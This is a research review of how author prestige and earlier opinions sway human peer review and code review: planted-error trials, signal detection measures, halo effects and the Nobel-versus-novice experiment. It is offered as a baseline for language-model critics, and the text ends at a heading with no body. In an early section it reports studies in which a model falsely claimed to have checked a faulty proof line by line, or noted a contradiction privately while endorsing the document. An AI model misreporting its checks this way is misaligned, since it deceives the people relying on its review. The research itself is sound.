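# Authority and anchoring in human code review and peer review, as a baseline for model critics

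## How a name or an earlier opinion can change a review

Peer review is the evaluation of scholarly work by people who know the field and did not write it. A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few such people, and each reports on its faults and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. Code review is the software equivalent. Google, which requires it for almost every change to its code, describes a cycle in which an engineer uploads a change, another engineer comments on it, the author revises it, and the reviewer marks it "looks good to me". The author cannot add the change to the codebase without that mark. Both kinds of review produce comments on particular points and an overall verdict, such as a score, an acceptance or an approval.

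A model critic is a language model that people use to find and report errors in work by people or other models. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an early one at OpenAI. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then compared the critic's reviews with those of other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about fifty minutes per review. The critic caught many more of the inserted bugs, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Human reviewers are the natural baseline for such a system because they do the same job on the same material, and because a model's results mean little without a comparison. For example, if a famous name lowers a model's detection rate by five points, whether that is alarming depends on how much the same name lowers a person's. The baseline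 is modest, since McAleese and colleagues thought that some people could surely beat their models. It is also becoming less purely human. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, found that 81% of the 447 Microsoft engineers they studied in late 2025 used AI at least occasionally when they reviewed code.

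### Noticing an error, reporting it, and the verdict

Noticing an error, reporting it and reaching a verdict are separate outcomes. A reviewer may notice an error but not report it. A reviewer may also report a serious flaw and still recommend acceptance, or reject the paper for unrelated reasons. Studies often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another, which matters here because names have affected verdicts more clearly than they have affected whether reviewers notice errors.

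Radiologists can look at an abnormality and still not report it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest films for lung nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In about 25%, the gaze rested on or near it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine counted as a failure of recognition. In the remaining 45%, the gaze stayed longer, but the radiologist still did not identify the nodule. Most of the errors therefore occurred even though the radiologist had looked in the right place. The 600-millisecond cutoff is a convention, however, and a long look does not prove that the radiologist recognized the nodule.

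Rank can widen the gap between the challenge a senior expects and the one a junior makes. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* describes hospital simulations in which senior doctors led a team and made scripted errors. Most of the seniors had expected an open challenge, but team members often stepped back or asked whether there was another option. *Facing hierarchy*, a small interview study, presented eight trainee obstetricians with a supervisor's dangerous decision, and one of their strategies was to restate the clinical facts. In a tally of reported errors, a hint like that might well count as silence.

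Language models show something similar, although the evidence is thinner. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a model received a single file containing a defective proof and a request for the usual sign-off. In the runs that certified the proof, the model restated the faulty step with the missing condition added and claimed to have checked the proof line by line. The paper tentatively suggests that the model may have failed to notice the defect because it recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. By contrast, in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted contradictions between distant sections of long documents and found runs in which the model's private record, collected separately from the review, accurately described the fault while the final report endorsed the document. Automated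 judges scored this behaviour too inconsistently for Fukui to establish a reliable rate, so the evidence is a set of cases.

To measure detection, researchers must know which errors a work contains, so they plant errors in it. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the review points out, and a false alarm is a report of an error where there is none. Since the detection rate counts reports, it can fall because reviewers notice fewer errors or because they leave out some that they notice. Counting rejections is no substitute, because a reviewer who rejects freely can score well on verdicts without having found any errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had model reviewers accept or reject recommendations with planted errors, then checked whether each correct rejection named the requirement that the recommendation violated. In their experiment, 98%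 did.

### What the reviewer knows beforehand

An authority effect is a change in a review caused by the rank, fame or claimed expertise of the author, or of someone who endorses the work, while the work stays the same. Famous authors may write better papers, so a higher acceptance rate for them does not show an authority effect. To test for one, an experiment has to attach different names to identical work.

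Anchoring is the pull of a judgement towards a value or opinion that the reviewer saw beforehand. The source does not need prestige, so a score of 8 from an anonymous colleague may raise a second reviewer's score. Deference means giving way to another person's standing or stated opinion, either against one's own examination of the work or without examining it. This is sometimes acceptable. Google asks reviewers to defer to authors on design and to propose an alternative only where it makes the code easier to understand or work better, but it counts any question a reviewer has about whether the code is comprehensible as valid. A note that a Nobel laureate has approved a proof contains both a name and an opinion. To separate their effects, an experimenter would need a version that attributes the same opinion to an unnamed person.

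In single-blind review, the reviewer knows who the author is, but the author does not know who the reviewer is. In double-blind review, neither knows who the other is. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American national standard, keeps these definitions but replaces "blind" with "anonymized" because some regard "blind" as ableist. Under its definition of double-blind review, the editor still sees both names. The standard also distinguishes reviewers who deal only with the editor from those who may read each other's reports before making a recommendation. Reviewers who read earlier reports may be anchored by them, even if the journal hides every name.

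### Sensitivity and criterion

When a reviewer reports fewer errors, signal detection theory distinguishes a reduced ability to tell good work from bad from a greater reluctance to report errors. It assumes that each piece of work, or each passage, gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty passages give more evidence on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer reports an error whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the averages for faulty and sound work, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

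Both follow from two observable rates. Let H be the share of faulty items that the reviewer reports and F the share of sound items on which the reviewer raises a false alarm. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard estimators:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of zero means the reviewer cannot tell faulty work from sound work. The value of c is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to report faults and negative when the reviewer reports them readily.

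A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and raises false alarms on 20% of sound items has a d' of about 1.1 and a c of 0.29, since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84. If the catch rate drops to 45% when a famous name is on the work, the meaning of that drop depends on what happens to the false alarm rate.

| | Errors caught | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No name shown | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.29 |
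| Famous name, fewer reports of every kind | 45% | 11% | 1.1 | 0.68 |
| Famous name, poorer discrimination | 45% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.48 |

If the false alarm rate has fallen to 11%, the reviewer separates good work from bad as well as before but speaks up less. If it is still 20%, the reviewer has lost some ability to tell them apart. (The criterion c rises in this case too, because it is measured from the midpoint between the distributions for sound and flawed work, and that midpoint has moved. The reviewer's threshold relative to sound work is unchanged.) Telling the reviewer to mention weaker suspicions would restore the 60% catch rate and 20% false alarm rate in the first case. In the second, it could restore the 60% catch rate only by raising false alarms to about 32% of sound items.

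A trial that counts only planted errors would give 45% in both cases. It must also include sound work and count the chances for a false alarm, which is difficult when reviewers write free comments on a long text. Fukui's solution was to have the models review versions of the same documents with the planted contradictions removed.

A single accuracy figure also hides the difference. Dong and colleagues compared two small models that had to decide whether a request called for a software tool. Their accuracies, averaged over the two kinds of request, were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most requests, including many where it should not have. Chen and colleagues found the same ambiguity among model reviewers. They showed five models restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements, and varied only the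 accompanying account of how carefully the recommender had checked. When the evidence did not show which restaurant it concerned, accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most elaborate one. It fell because false alarms rose from 39% to 60%, while the models still caught at least 99% of the errors. Sensitivity stayed roughly level, at 2.4 and 2.7, and the criterion moved towards rejection.

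These estimates have weak points. When a reviewer catches nearly everything, z(H) approaches infinity, and researchers adjust the counts slightly to keep it finite, so a d' from near-perfect detection depends on a few misses. The formulas also assume that the evidence from faulty items varies as much as the evidence from sound ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three language models across 168,000 factual judgements and found that it fails. If the spread were equal, a plot of z(H) against z(F) would have a slope of 1, but the models tuned to follow instructions had slopes of 0.52 to 0.63. Human recognition memory is closer to 1, with a slope of about 0.80. With a slope of 0.6, a reviewer who changed only the threshold, reducing false alarms from 20% to 11%, would seem to improve from a d' of 1.1 to about 1.25. Small differences in d' between two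 conditions therefore deserve little weight, especially for models.

### When trusting a name is rational

A reviewer who thinks better of a change because a senior engineer wrote it may be reasoning correctly. Suppose that 10% of senior engineers' changes and 30% of junior engineers' changes carry a serious defect, and that the reviewer catches 60% of defective changes and raises a false alarm on 20% of sound ones, whoever the author is. Of 100 senior changes, 10 are defective and the reviewer passes 4 of these; 90 are sound and the reviewer passes 72. A clean review therefore leaves a defect in 4 cases out of 76, about 5%. Of 100 junior changes the reviewer passes 12 defective ones and 56 sound ones, and 12 out of 68 is about 18%. In general, if p is the share of defective changes before review, Bayes' theorem gives

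P(defect after a clean review) = p(1 − H) / [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

When this reviewer objects to a senior developer's change, the change has a real defect 25% of the time, compared with 56% for a junior developer's change.

Such a difference can justify a different verdict on the same clean review, and a different amount of effort. If a defect that reaches users costs ten times as much as a second review, and the second reviewer catches 60% of what the first one missed, a second review saves about 30% of its cost on the senior change and slightly more than its full cost on the junior change. It is therefore worthwhile only for the junior change. This assumes that the base rates are right. If senior engineers take on the harder changes, the 10% figure for them may be wrong.

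In signal detection terms, a base rate affects the threshold. Someone who knows that defects are rare should want more evidence before declaring one, but this knowledge doesn't make sound and faulty code look more alike. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models that had to judge whether texts were AI-written. When the prompt put the proportion of AI texts at 80% instead of 20%, the threshold shifted towards answering "AI" in 48 of the 72 comparisons and never shifted the other way, while sensitivity stayed about the same. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text regardless of the stated proportion. So models can use a stated base rate in roughly the right way, though some ignore it.

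None of this excuses missing a visible error. The 5% risk after a clean review of senior work holds only if the reviewer reads carefully enough to catch 60% of defects. If the name lowers that rate to 45% with false alarms unchanged, the risk is 7%, and if the reviewer approves without reading, it is the original 10%. Strong evidence should also outweigh the author's name. If the reviewer finds an input that crashes the program, and such a finding is a thousand times more likely when the change is defective than when it is sound, the chance of a defect is above 99% for either author.

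An author's reputation can also be counted twice. An editor or project owner who can see who the author is may already allow for it. If the reviewer has also done so, by leaving out doubts they would have raised about an unknown author's work, the editor may take a clean report for independent support when it partly reflects the author's reputation. Including those doubts takes little effort and lets the editor decide how much to discount them. Reviewers have limited time, and one with ten changes to read may sensibly hurry through those by senior authors, accepting a risk of missed errors that can be estimated. But a reviewer who reads those changes for just as long as the others and passes over a fault because of who wrote it gains nothing.

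### Status and halo

Status characteristics theory, from the sociology of small groups, offers one reason why a name might have more influence than the base rates warrant. In *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*, Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1971) set out to explain why people of higher standing talk more and prevail more often in groups with a common task, even when their standing has no bearing on the task. They drew partly on a study of bomber crews, in which pilots had more influence over decisions than navigators, and navigators more than gunners. This held even when the pilot was wrong or the task had little to do with flying.

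In the theory, a status characteristic is a property, such as rank or education, that people value more in one form than another and use to infer other abilities. People treat status as relevant to a new task unless they already believe it isn't. They may know that a professor is no more likely than a student to be good at basketball, but on a task where they hold no such belief, they expect the professor to do better. The summary of *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* describes an accompanying experiment that paired 180 Air Force sergeants with either an officer or a lower-ranking airman. Sergeants had low expectations of their own performance when paired with an officer and high expectations when paired with an airman.

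Butler and colleagues apply the theory to code review, where a job title may stand in for knowledge of the author's skill. The theory fits well, though not perfectly. Berger and colleagues limited it to people who work on a shared problem and may legitimately adopt one another's opinions. That describes a team reviewing its own code better than a referee reading a manuscript alone.

The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression of a person on judgements of their particular qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) distinguish a weak version, in which people use their overall impression to guess at qualities they know little about, from a strong one, in which the impression alters judgements they have enough information to make independently. They showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who was warm in one and cold in the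 other. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The second group also had a lower opinion of his accent. When other students watched the films without sound, their ratings of his looks and mannerisms hardly differed between the two, so the effect did not come from a visible difference such as more smiling in one film. An experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson cite, is closer to reviewing. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor.

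Applied to reviewing, the status account suggests that a reviewer notices something odd but concludes that the senior author probably had a reason for it. The halo account suggests that the passage looks less odd to the reviewer in the first place. Both effects can shift the reviewer's criterion without reducing sensitivity. If a good impression makes faulty and sound passages look better by the same amount, catches and false alarms both fall and d' stays the same, as it would if the reviewer had noticed the faults and kept quiet. A fall in d' would point to something else, such as more careless reading.

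Asking the reviewers cannot settle the matter either. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's students denied that their liking for the lecturer had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold interview reversed the causation, reporting that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

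## Planted errors in medical journals, with authors named or hidden

Because reviewers cannot reliably report whether a name has swayed them, researchers show authors' names to some reviewers, hide them from others and compare the results. Hilda Bastian's *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* lists ten randomised trials of this kind, seven of them in medicine. Most recorded verdicts or ratings of the reviews. Fewer trials count the errors reviewers detect. Of the 24 randomised trials gathered in *Effects of Experimental Interventions to Improve the Biomedical Peer-Review Process* (Gaudino, Robinson and colleagues, 2021), only three did, and two of those compared reviewers who saw the authors' names with reviewers who did not.

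### What reviewers find when nobody sees a name

The largest count of planted errors comes from a trial of reviewer training at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. They sent the papers out one at a time, several months apart, and trained two of the three groups of reviewers after the first paper. Two researchers who did not know the reviewers' groups counted the major errors each review identified, and their counts agreed closely.

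*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later analysed 607 reviewers from the trial. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. None of them saw the authors' names, so deference cannot explain the errors they missed. They most often caught a flaw in how patients had been randomised. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

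The reviewers' recommendations were much better than their error counts. Schroter and colleagues considered the papers so poor that rejection was the right recommendation, and 76% of the untrained reviewers rejected the second one, although they reported on average only 2.13 of its nine major errors. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, and Schroter and colleagues thought that some reviewers had stopped after finding one.

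The 30% figure may overstate how well reviewers in general detect errors. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued (2.11 versus 2.67), and all the reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. The figure also depends on which errors the researchers planted, so it cannot serve as a target for a model critic working on different papers.

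### Real authors, named or hidden

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, had already tested the effect of names at the same journal. They took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted but not yet printed, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, randomly divided into five groups. Two groups received the paper without the authors' names and affiliations, and two received it with them. One group in each pair had to sign its reports. They sent the fifth group the paper in the journal's usual way, with the names visible and no mention of a study, to check whether knowing about the experiment changed how people reviewed.

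The researchers received 221 reports, from 53% of the reviewers. The average report commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Reviewers who could not see the authors' names mentioned an average of 1.7 weaknesses if they signed their reports and 2.1 if they did not. Reviewers who could see the names mentioned 1.8 if they signed and 1.9 if they did not. The last figure includes the fifth group. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the averages with and without names were nearly identical.

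Reviewers found an average of two errors, but individual results varied widely. Martyn (2011), in *Peer review*, retells the experiment as a conversation between a journal editor and Socrates. The editor admits that a few reviewers commented on four or five of the errors, more identified one or two, and quite a lot found none. He also concedes that hardly anyone is trained to review.

One of the reviewers has objected that counting the errors they reported missed what reviewers do. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, had described an experiment there with eight inserted errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, responded in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had been one of the reviewers, without knowing it was an experiment. She had told the *BMJ* that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three and offered to supply more, but the editors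 never asked. In her view, the *BMJ* treated review as a search for errors when it is a matter of judgement, and many reviewers would have done as she did. Her letter is one person's recollection, but if a reviewer always stops at three flaws, seeing an author's name could change how many she notices without changing how many she lists.

Godlee and colleagues found that reviewers who did not know who the authors were were less likely to recommend rejection (odds ratio 0.5, 95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0), which is the opposite of a prestige effect. If half of the reviewers who saw the names had recommended rejection, an odds ratio of 0.5 would mean that a third of the others did. The interval reaches 1, which means no difference, so the result may well be due to chance. But a name could plausibly count against a paper, because reviewers may be harder on authors they have never heard of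 or whose earlier work they disliked.

### Two past presidents as authors

Kanu Okike of the Kaiser Moanalua Medical Center in Honolulu and colleagues fabricated a manuscript and attributed it to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, both from prominent institutions (Medical Xpress, *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige*, 2016). Between June 2014 and August 2015 they sent it to reviewers for *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, only some of whom saw the names. The reviewers had heard that a study would take place within the year and could opt out, but they did not know which paper was the test. The manuscript contained five subtle errors, some of which were numerical, according to Henry's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*.

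*Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, the University of Washington's registry entry for the trial, records the investigators' predictions that reviewers who saw the names would recommend publication more often (the primary outcome), give the methods section higher marks and find fewer of the errors. The investigators deliberately delayed registering the trial because a reviewer who came across a public entry might have recognised the test paper. As a result, nobody outside the team can confirm when they made the predictions, though they did report that the one about errors failed.

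The other two predictions held. Of the reviewers who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. Gaudino and colleagues give the ratio between the groups as 1.28 (interval 1.06 to 1.39) and the difference in manuscript score as 1.35 points (interval 0.56 to 2.13). Okike told Retraction Watch, in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities*, that ratings rose by around one point on a ten-point scale and that the rise was significant in seven of eight categories. One of these was the quality of the methods, which were worded identically for both groups, so the rise resembles Nisbett and Wilson's strong halo effect.

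Detection did not differ between the groups, which both found fewer than one of the five errors on average. Okike called the significance of this unclear. The team had made the errors subtle to avoid spoiling the general impression of the paper, and he suggested that reviewers might have been focusing on larger issues instead of typos.

This may also help to explain why the names changed reviewers' recommendations without a measurable change in how many errors they found. A reviewer who has found one planted error or none must base a recommendation on something else, such as whether the study seems plausible and competently run, and a distinguished author's name affects those impressions. On this reading, the names changed how reviewers felt about the parts of the paper where they saw no problems, and had little to do with the errors. The result is equally compatible with a real drop in detection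 too small to show up among 119 reviewers.

### How large an effect the trials could have missed

A floor effect occurs when a measure is already so close to its minimum that it has little room to fall. If reviewers who didn't see the authors' names found 0.8 of the surgeons' five errors, a generous reading of "fewer than one", their detection rate was 16%. Even if seeing the names had stopped reviewers from reporting any errors, that rate could have fallen by only 16 percentage points. The acceptance rate, by contrast, could have risen by 32 points from 68%, and it rose by 19.

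The trial was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. If reviewers who did not see the names had an independent 16% chance of detecting each of the five errors, they would have found 0.8 errors on average. If famous names cut that average by a quarter, to 0.6, a trial with 62 reviewers who saw the names and 57 who did not would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the names would have had to cut the average roughly in half. If reviewers who did not see the names found only 0.5 errors on average, the names would have had to cut that to about 0.2 for the same chance.

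The *BMJ* trial had more reviewers and more errors for them to find, but it too could have missed a moderate effect. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, count 184 reports from its first four groups, which leaves 37 from the fifth. If the reports came back evenly, about 92 reviewers worked without names and 129 with them. For the variation between reviewers, the best available figure comes from the training trial, where *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. With the same variation here, the standard error of the difference between named and hidden authors would be

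1.9 × √(1/92 + 1/129) ≈ 0.26 errors

A 95% confidence interval would then extend about half an error on each side of the observed difference, which was close to zero. Half an error is about a quarter of what these reviewers found. The 1.9 may be a little high for a paper with eight errors, but with 1.5 the interval would still extend 0.4 of an error on each side. If seeing the authors' names lowered the detection rate by five percentage points, reviewers would find 0.4 fewer of the eight errors on average, a difference too small for this trial to detect.

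Some reviewers in the group without names may also have known who the authors were. In another trial at the *BMJ*, according to Bastian, 42% of reviewers correctly identified authors whose names the journal had removed. If the same share did so here, a true effect of 0.5 errors would have been measured as about 0.3. The surgeons' trial avoided this problem because its manuscript was fabricated and had no real authors to recognise.

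Early stopping could have hidden an effect in the surgeons' trial as well. More of the reviewers who were not shown the authors' names declined to recommend acceptance, and a reviewer who has decided against a paper may, like Greenhalgh, list a few reasons and leave out the rest. That group would then have reported a smaller share of the errors it noticed, making the two groups look more alike than they were. Nobody has measured how often this happens. In the training trial, reviewers who rejected a paper reported more errors than the others, so early stopping there was too weak to reverse the usual link between finding errors and rejecting.

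A difference can be detected even when reviewers find few errors. The training raised the number of major errors found in the second paper from 2.13 to 3.14 in one group and 2.96 in the other, and Schroter and colleagues detected both increases easily with several hundred reviewers. A trial by Seth Leopold of the University of Washington and colleagues, described in Science News' *Journal bias*, is an even closer parallel. They planted five subtle errors in a fictitious study of antibiotics and sent it to more than 200 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, one of which Okike's team later used. In one version of the paper, one treatment worked better than the other, and in the second version there was no difference. Reviewers of the no-difference version were at least twice as likely to catch at least one error. If famous names had affected detection that strongly, the trial by Okike's team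 would probably have shown it, even with 119 reviewers.

The trials make it unlikely that a distinguished name halves the number of errors reviewers report, but they don't rule out a loss of a tenth or a quarter. More reviewers would narrow this range, but the choice of errors matters more. On the same assumptions as before, a trial would need about 235 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6. If the manuscript contained ten errors that reviewers caught half the time, the original 119 reviewers would almost always be enough to detect a fall of a quarter. These figures are somewhat optimistic because some reviewers are more thorough than others, so real counts vary more than they would if each error were caught independently. A better trial would also need a version of the paper without the planted errors, to measure false alarms.

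Science News also reports an older experiment that comes close to testing prestige. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, and colleagues gave Scandinavian reviewers the same paper either in English or in their own language. The reviewers rated the English version as stronger and more often missed the statistical and other minor errors that Riis had planted in it. Perhaps English gave the paper an authority that made them less critical, but reading in a foreign language could by itself make small errors harder to notice.

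### Trials that rated the whole review

Several other trials hid authors' names and asked editors to rate the resulting reviews. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), McNutt and colleagues sent each of 127 manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* to two reviewers and hid the names from one of them, chosen at random. Reviews by those who did not see the names scored 3.5 on a five-point scale, against 3.1 for the others. Van Rooyen, Godlee, Evans and colleagues (1998) ran a larger trial at the *BMJ*, with 309 manuscripts and two reviewers for each, and found no meaningful difference in the quality of the reviews, the recommendations or the time spent. Gaudino and colleagues put the difference in quality at 0.02 points, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.14.

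Bruce and colleagues pooled the trials of this kind and found that hiding names had a small positive effect on review quality that was compatible with zero (a standardised difference of 0.12, from −0.12 to 0.36). The pooled odds ratio for recommending rejection was 0.77 (from 0.39 to 1.50). Results varied between trials more than chance would predict, so the average may not describe any one journal well.

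An editor's rating of a review is not very sensitive to missed errors. The scale that van Rooyen's team used has eight items, which cover the methods but also matters such as the importance of the question, the originality of the work and how constructive the comments are. Schroter and colleagues used the same version of the scale in the training trial, where self-taught reviewers found one more major error than untrained ones, an increase of nearly half, but their quality score rose by only 0.29 points. If scores and counts always moved in that proportion, van Rooyen's interval would allow a difference of almost half an error in either direction, about the same uncertainty as in the trial that counted errors. The proportion is a rough guide at best, since the training aimed specifically at finding flaws.

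Random variation between reviewers is a further obstacle. Tim Pleskac and colleagues compared reviews with authors named and with authors hidden, using submissions to a conference on judgement and decision making. In UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), Pleskac says variability between reviewers was by far the biggest effect they measured. Knowing who the authors were made little difference to the reliability or validity of the reviewers' scores.

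An advantage for established authors does not necessarily come from their names. Fisher and colleagues (1994) found that authors with more previous articles received better scores from reviewers who could not see who they were, but not from reviewers who could. The experienced authors may have written better papers, and the reviewers who saw the names may have judged the papers by other standards or corrected for reputation. Gaudino and colleagues describe this result backwards, but the correlations they print, −0.45 without names and −0.14 with them, agree with Fisher's finding because a lower score is better.

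### A famous name compared with no name

Neither of the trials that counted errors compared a famous name with an obscure one on the same paper. Godlee and colleagues showed or hid the author names on one accepted manuscript and did not vary how eminent the authors were. Their trial tested whether knowing the authors matters, and a null result there is weak evidence about the effect of a Nobel laureate's name. Okike and colleagues used eminent authors, but compared showing their names with hiding them.

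Hiding the names does not create a neutral baseline, because reviewers may imagine a typical author for that journal or try to guess the real one. Some of the 19-point gap in acceptance could come from reviewers being more lenient towards anyone they can identify, and the rest from the presidents' standing. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch interview pointed out that the team had not varied prestige. Another wondered whether anonymous review might have made reviewers harsher because it was unfamiliar. That is less likely at this journal, which regularly used both systems and let authors choose between them.

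The gap between a famous and an obscure name would be wider than 19 points if reviewers mark down unknown authors, and narrower if they are kinder to any named author than to an anonymous one. A later experiment with a finance paper compared a Nobel laureate's name, a little-known researcher's name and no name.

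## One finance paper under a Nobel laureate's name and an unknown one

Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua wrote the finance paper. Both worked at Chapman University in California, so an editor could show reviewers either name without changing the institution. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar in December 2021. Inoua, an early-career research associate, had 42. For the study *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The research team included Smith, Inoua and Stefan Palan, the journal editor who signed the invitations.

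The manuscript was a 54-page study of how the possibility of resale makes asset markets unstable. Palan (2023) calls it a little unorthodox in *What's in a name?*, so reviewers were unlikely to nearly all accept it or nearly all reject it. The authors had not posted or presented it anywhere, so reviewers could not identify them by searching for the title.

### Separating willingness to review from the verdict

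A famous name may change both who agrees to review a paper and what those reviewers think of it. If Smith's name attracted his admirers as reviewers, the verdicts would be kinder even if seeing the name changed no one's opinion of the paper.

Huber and colleagues varied the name in the invitation and the name on the manuscript separately. In three of the five arms, the invitation named nobody, so reviewers could learn the author's name only from the manuscript. The name could not have influenced whether they accepted the invitation, so the comparison of verdicts uses these three arms. In the other two, the invitation and the manuscript gave the same name. No reviewer saw both authors' names. The team assigned everyone at an institution to the same arm so that colleagues would not discover the experiment by comparing notes.

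People who accepted the invitation then learned that their review would also be part of a study, and 81% consented. In each of the three main arms, 21% to 23% of those who received the manuscript never sent a report, so there is little sign that reviewers dropped out because of the name on the title page.

| Name in invitation | Name on manuscript | Agreed to review (of those who replied) | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
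|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Smith | 29.9% | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | None | 35.4% | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| None | Inoua | 27.9% | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Smith | Smith | 38.5% | 107 | 18.7% | 29.9% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 28.5% | 114 | 51.8% | 29.8% | 14.9% | 3.5% |

Smith's name made people somewhat more willing to review. Of those who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named him, compared with 30.7% across the three arms with anonymous invitations and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Huber and colleagues report this advantage as highly significant, but it deserves some caution because acceptance rates in the three anonymous arms ranged from 27.9% to 35.4% even though the emails were identical. That spread is almost as large as the effect of Smith's name, possibly because the team invited the most recently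 published researchers first and needed more invitations in some arms than in others to collect 100 reports.

The verdicts differed far more. Among reviewers who had accepted an anonymous invitation, 23% recommended rejection when the manuscript carried Smith's name, 48% when it carried no name and 65% when it carried Inoua's. With about 100 reports in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the 43-point gap between the two names is about 30 to 55 points. Compared with anonymity, the baseline in the medical trials, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 26 points (interval 13 to 38) and Inoua's raised it by 17 (interval 4 to 30). These differences matter because a paper that survived the first round at this journal had a 93% chance of publication.

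Racial bias, as well as fame, may have contributed to the gap. Huber and colleagues point out that Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned.

The gap was also smaller when the invitation named the author. Of the reviewers who saw Inoua's name in the invitation, 52% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who learned it later. Perhaps people who dismiss unknown authors had declined to review. The difference is only moderately significant (p = 0.03), but it matters in practice because many journals name authors in their invitations. At such a journal, the gap between Smith and Inoua would have been 33 points, and Inoua would have done about as well as with no name at all. Huber and colleagues call hiding names a minimum requirement for unbiased review. Their results support this mainly because it removes the famous author's advantage, since it does much less to help the unknown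 author.

### The ratings by criterion

Reviewers also answered six standard questions about the paper. The next table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement in the three arms with anonymous invitations.

| Statement | Inoua | No name | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject is worth investigating | 42% | 50% | 76% |
| The information is new | 19% | 35% | 61% |
| The data support the conclusions | 21% | 36% | 58% |
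| The paper suits the journal | 24% | 35% | 64% |
| The organisation is appropriate | 8% | 14% | 48% |
| The figures and tables are appropriate | 20% | 29% | 62% |

Smith's name significantly raised all six ratings compared with no name. Inoua's name lowered all six, but significantly only for novelty, support for the conclusions, and the figures and tables.

The ratings of the paper's organisation are the most revealing. Of the reviewers who saw no name, 49% strongly disagreed that the organisation was appropriate, compared with 61% of those who saw Inoua's name and 13% of those who saw Smith's. A laureate's track record might reasonably reassure reviewers about a simulation that nobody has time to rerun, but it is much less relevant to the order of the sections, which every reviewer could see. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, and these ratings look like the strong version of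 it. A more charitable reading is that reviewers took an odd structure for a mistake when they saw an unknown author's name and for a deliberate choice when they saw Smith's.

Flattery is an unlikely explanation. The reports were anonymous, so a reviewer could not win Smith's favour by being kind, and few of the 534 reviewers can have known him personally. The experiment does not show which other mechanism was at work. Kevin Boudreau, an economist who reviewed the field experiments on peer review, argues in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026) that studies of this kind establish that names change evaluations but cannot separate favouritism from a sensible inference about quality, or either of these from a change in how closely reviewers read.

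### A kinder verdict without a count of errors

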